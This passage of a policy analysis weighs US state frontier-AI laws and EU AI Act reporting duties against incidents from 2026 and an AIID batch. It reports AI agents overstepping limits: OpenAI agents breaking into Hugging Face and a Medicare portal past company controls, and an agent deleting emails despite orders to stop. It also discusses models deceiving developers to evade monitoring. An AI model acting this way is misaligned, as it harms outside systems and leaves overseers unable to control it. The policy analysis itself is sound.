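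The three state laws cover *frontier models*, general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident;
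- a developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. The theft of a developer's best model wouldn't trigger a report if nobody was injured. An agent that destroyed $900 million of property without deceiving its developer probably wouldn't trigger one either. The law's whistleblower chapter does cover model theft that leads to property damage, so the narrower wording for reports looks deliberate.

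The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four clauses. New York replaced its 2025 text in March 2026 with one closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

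California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but it can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million for failing to do so, up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can impose fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

A report to California must include four facts: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Illinois requires the first three from developers, and its reporting form also covers internal use. Neither state asks which version of the model was running, when staff first noticed the problem, or how many people use the system. Without the number of users, even a complete set of reports would not give a rate of harm. The same gap limits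 the federal crash data on robotaxis.

### Federal and Californian plans

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no federal law clearly required AI companies to report AI failures as of 30 November 2026. The White House has relied mostly on agreements. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary government review of new frontier models. In September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. In October the administration demanded that companies notify it of incidents, but it set no clear penalty for failing to do so.

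A bill in Congress would create a legal duty to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, even before it causes harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). For now, according to the same article, a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the incident also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule.

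California may be the first to widen its law. On 18 November, the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let officials order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents them as proposals, so they are not yet binding. They have some support from industry. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

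### Six events against the thresholds

The next table treats each event as if it had happened where the law applies, with all the laws fully in force.

| Event | The three state laws | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No | No | Disputed |
| An OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare statistics portal | No | No | Disputed |
| A user dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot | Probably not | No | Yes, if the chatbot contributed |
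| Police arrest the wrong person after a false face match | No | Probably | No |
| A scammer clones a relative's voice | No | No | Probably not |
| A lawyer files an invented court citation | No | No | No |

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold. The text of the law supports them. The attack injured nobody, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The only remaining clause that could apply is the one on deception, which excludes tests designed to elicit deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls during a hacking test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. The lawyer would still have to show that the agents deceived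 OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted Wiener's earlier and broader bill, which Newsom vetoed.

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

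Article 55 may also not have applied to the model involved. The Next Web notes that the article's duties begin once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. This looks like the harder objection to answer, because the seriousness of a breach is irrelevant if the duty never applied to the model.

Companies may report more to the EU than the Act requires. OpenAI also filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked, although the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. The Commission says that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and companies may report out of caution, as Dutch organisations seem to have done with data breaches.

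The Medicare portal case raises the same questions as the Hugging Face case. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. A 72-hour deadline would have been a big improvement, but the state laws wouldn't have imposed one for this breach. Even if they had, OpenAI would have had to tell a state office, not the portal's owner.

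Under the state laws, the chatbot-related death of one user counts as a reportable incident only if it resulted from theft of the model's weights or a "loss of control". SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, and a harmful answer to a suicidal user may not qualify, because the chatbot is still operating normally when it replies. Article 55 is broader because it also covers deaths that a model leads to "indirectly". However, the provider first decides whether its model contributed to the death, and it may be denying in court that it did.

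The state laws and Article 55 don't cover wrongful arrests caused by face-recognition software, because the software isn't a general-purpose model. But police use of it is high-risk under the EU Act, and a false match that leads to a wrongful detention could well breach rules that protect fundamental rights. Reporting is difficult in practice because the provider has the main duty to report, while the police are the ones who know about the arrest.

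SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretence only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision and the theft could cause more than $1 billion in damage or harm more than 50 people. Cloning a daughter's voice to extort $13,000 from a parent meets none of these conditions. In the EU, the loss might count as harm to property, but probably not as *serious* harm, and many voice tools don't run on the kind of model that Article 55 covers.

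An invented citation in a lawyer's brief rarely causes a harm on either list. It might be reportable if a judge relied on it, because the EU Act treats software intended to help judges research the law as high-risk. An ordinary chatbot would probably fall outside that category, even if a judge used it for research.

### How many recorded incidents would require a report

The AIID's batch for May to July 2026 allows a broader test. Atherton lists 148 new entries with their titles, and the figures below are this reference's own rough count based on those titles. The rule was as follows:

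- Treat all the laws as fully in force, and every event as if it had happened where they apply.
- Take each allegation in a title as true.
- Assume that general-purpose models from the large developers meet the laws' size thresholds.
- Count an entry if its title links a covered system to a harm that the law lists.
- Mark it as disputed if the answer depends on a contested reading of the law or on facts missing from the title.

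| Result | Entries | AIID numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A state law would require a report | 0 | None |
| Article 55 would: deaths and serious injuries linked to ChatGPT | 7 | 1487, 1488, 1489, 1491, 1535, 1569, 1609 |
| Article 73 would: face recognition, hiring, layoffs and monitoring of drivers | 5 | 1476, 1545, 1575, 1584, 1617 |
| Disputed under EU law | 10 | 1471, 1510, 1511, 1534, 1556, 1562, 1573, 1604, 1606, 1613 |
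| No report under any of the laws | 126 | The rest |

At least one law would therefore have required a report for 12 of the 148 entries:

12 / 148 ≈ 8%

Counting all the disputed entries raises the share to 15%. These include the Hugging Face attack (1604), the takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot (1510) and failures of a face-verification system that reportedly disrupted access to social grants in South Africa (1606). Another reader could easily classify three or four entries differently. In entry 1488, for example, the only stated link to AI is that someone consulted ChatGPT about hiding bodies before and after two students were killed, which is weak evidence that the model contributed.

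The rule also overstates the laws' reach because it ignores when and where each event happened. Six of the seven ChatGPT cases happened before Article 55 took effect in August 2025, and the seventh happened in Florida. All five Article 73 cases involve American companies or police forces. Under the laws in force at the time and place of each event, few or none of the 148 would clearly have required a report.

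Scams and political influence operations make up 52 of the entries, more than a third, and none of them counts as a reportable incident. The people behind them won't report themselves, and the AI tool's provider often doesn't know how they used it. Another 18 entries involve robots, vehicles and other physical systems. The federal crash-reporting order already covers some of these.

The deadliest events can also fall outside the laws. Entry 1492 concerns a US strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI-enabled targeting system. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU Act doesn't apply to military systems.

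The 8% is a share of incidents already known outside the companies. It doesn't measure how many unknown incidents the laws would reveal, and revealing those is the more important benefit of a reporting duty. But a threshold that excludes a publicised attack on another company would also exclude a similar attack that nobody had noticed.

### The dispute over scope

SB 53's supporters see the law partly as a way to collect evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad policy, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Better information on the risks would make it easier to decide when to regulate. The law's incident reports won't supply much of it, since none of the 148 entries meets the reporting threshold, but California will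 also receive developers' summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues say the state will need to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for an AI policy research organisation, points out that the public learned of the recent break-ins from companies, government testers and independent researchers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Kara recommends compulsory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. He also wants:

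- independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, including near misses;
- more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it;
- rules on which data developers must preserve;
- trial "safe harbours", which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports;
- plans to fix the failures, with checks that developers carry them out and share the lessons.

The Hugging Face attack shows why several of these would help. At first, nobody knew whose agents were responsible. Kara writes that the voluntary investigations were too limited in scope to answer important questions. EU law wouldn't have required an independent investigation.

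Mandatory reporting of near misses is the most difficult item on the list. If each of the tens of thousands of problematic cases under investigation by September required a report within 72 hours, a small state office would struggle to find the important ones. A narrower trigger, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission, would be more practical. It would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents and the break-ins by Claude and Gemini, but not the many failed attempts.

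These changes would improve regulators' knowledge of the most powerful models more than they would raise the overall count. State law would probably cover about three of the 148 entries: the Hugging Face attack, an internal Meta agent whose advice allegedly exposed sensitive data, and a Claude model that posted details of a security exploit on public websites during a test.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the laws target the wrong companies, because a threshold based on computing power ignores what an AI agent can do once connected to a bank account or a web browser. It proposes judging risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and extending reporting along the whole supply chain. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't see what happens after release. In June 2026, researchers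 at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, a reporting duty on frontier developers might not apply to anybody.

In one AIID entry, an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta AI researcher's emails despite her commands to stop. OpenClaw is free software that people run themselves with a model of their choice, so the model's maker may never hear about a failure like this. Extending the reporting duty to deployers would help most where the deployer is an organisation with records, such as an employer or a police force, but it would be hard to enforce against private users.

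Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that overly broad reporting rules would burden developers and deployers, collect information that isn't useful and open the way to lawsuits. He prefers a focus on critical incidents that involve specific capabilities.

The state laws are already close to that preference. Judging by the AIID's batch, they will require very little reporting work, so the objection about burden is weak against them. That objection is stronger against a duty to report every near miss. The FDA's device reports also support Thierer's point about unhelpful data, since researchers often can't tell from them whether AI played a part.

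Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, replies in the same article that reporting reduces a company's risk from lawsuits. She argues that a company that took part and acted on what it learned can show a court that it behaved reasonably. That may help a careful company, but the lawyers who discourage written findings after data breaches would probably give AI companies the same advice. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but it doesn't stop a plaintiff from asking the company for its copy. A safe harbour could remove that risk, though it would also make it harder for injured people to prove their case.

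### What mandatory and voluntary channels collect

Much of this dispute is about which events companies should have to report and which they should report voluntarily. Wei and Heim examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to see what AI could borrow from them. Their framework compares systems by their goal, who sends and receives the reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what follows a report.

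A compulsory system needs a threshold that companies can recognise and regulators can enforce. Such thresholds work best for severe events, which are a small part of what goes wrong. In hospital studies that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of safety events caused serious injury, 18% caused minor injury and 82% caused none. Mandatory reporting of serious injuries alone would have captured fewer than 1% of these events, and mandatory reporting of all injuries would have captured fewer than 20%. The proportions for AI could be very different, but most of the state laws' thresholds are even higher than serious injury to one person.

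Voluntary channels can capture the other events if people feel safe using them. That safety is hard to combine with enforcement, and Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability. US aviation separates the two. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way.

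Illinois takes nearly the opposite approach, requiring developers to send incident reports to the attorney general, who is also the only official who can sue them under the act. That may be reasonable for deaths, where accountability matters a lot, but it's a poor way to learn about near misses that companies could keep to themselves.

Jeanmarie would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and would leave near misses and operational failures to a voluntary channel. Under that split, OpenAI could have chosen whether to report the Hugging Face attack, while Kara would have required a report.

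The events of 2026 support Kara's position on this type of incident. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins voluntarily, but OpenAI and Google disclosed theirs only under outside pressure. Compulsory reporting of break-ins would also require little judgement from the company, since transcripts usually show which system an agent entered. A voluntary channel is better for less clear cases, such as an employee's suspicion that a model is misleading its testers.

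New York could move in this direction without a new law, because its office can make rules and add requirements such as follow-up reports, according to PolicyRisk. All three states plan to accept reports from the public, which could reveal failures that a developer missed or chose not to report. In California and Illinois, however, officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so a user's warning could go unread.
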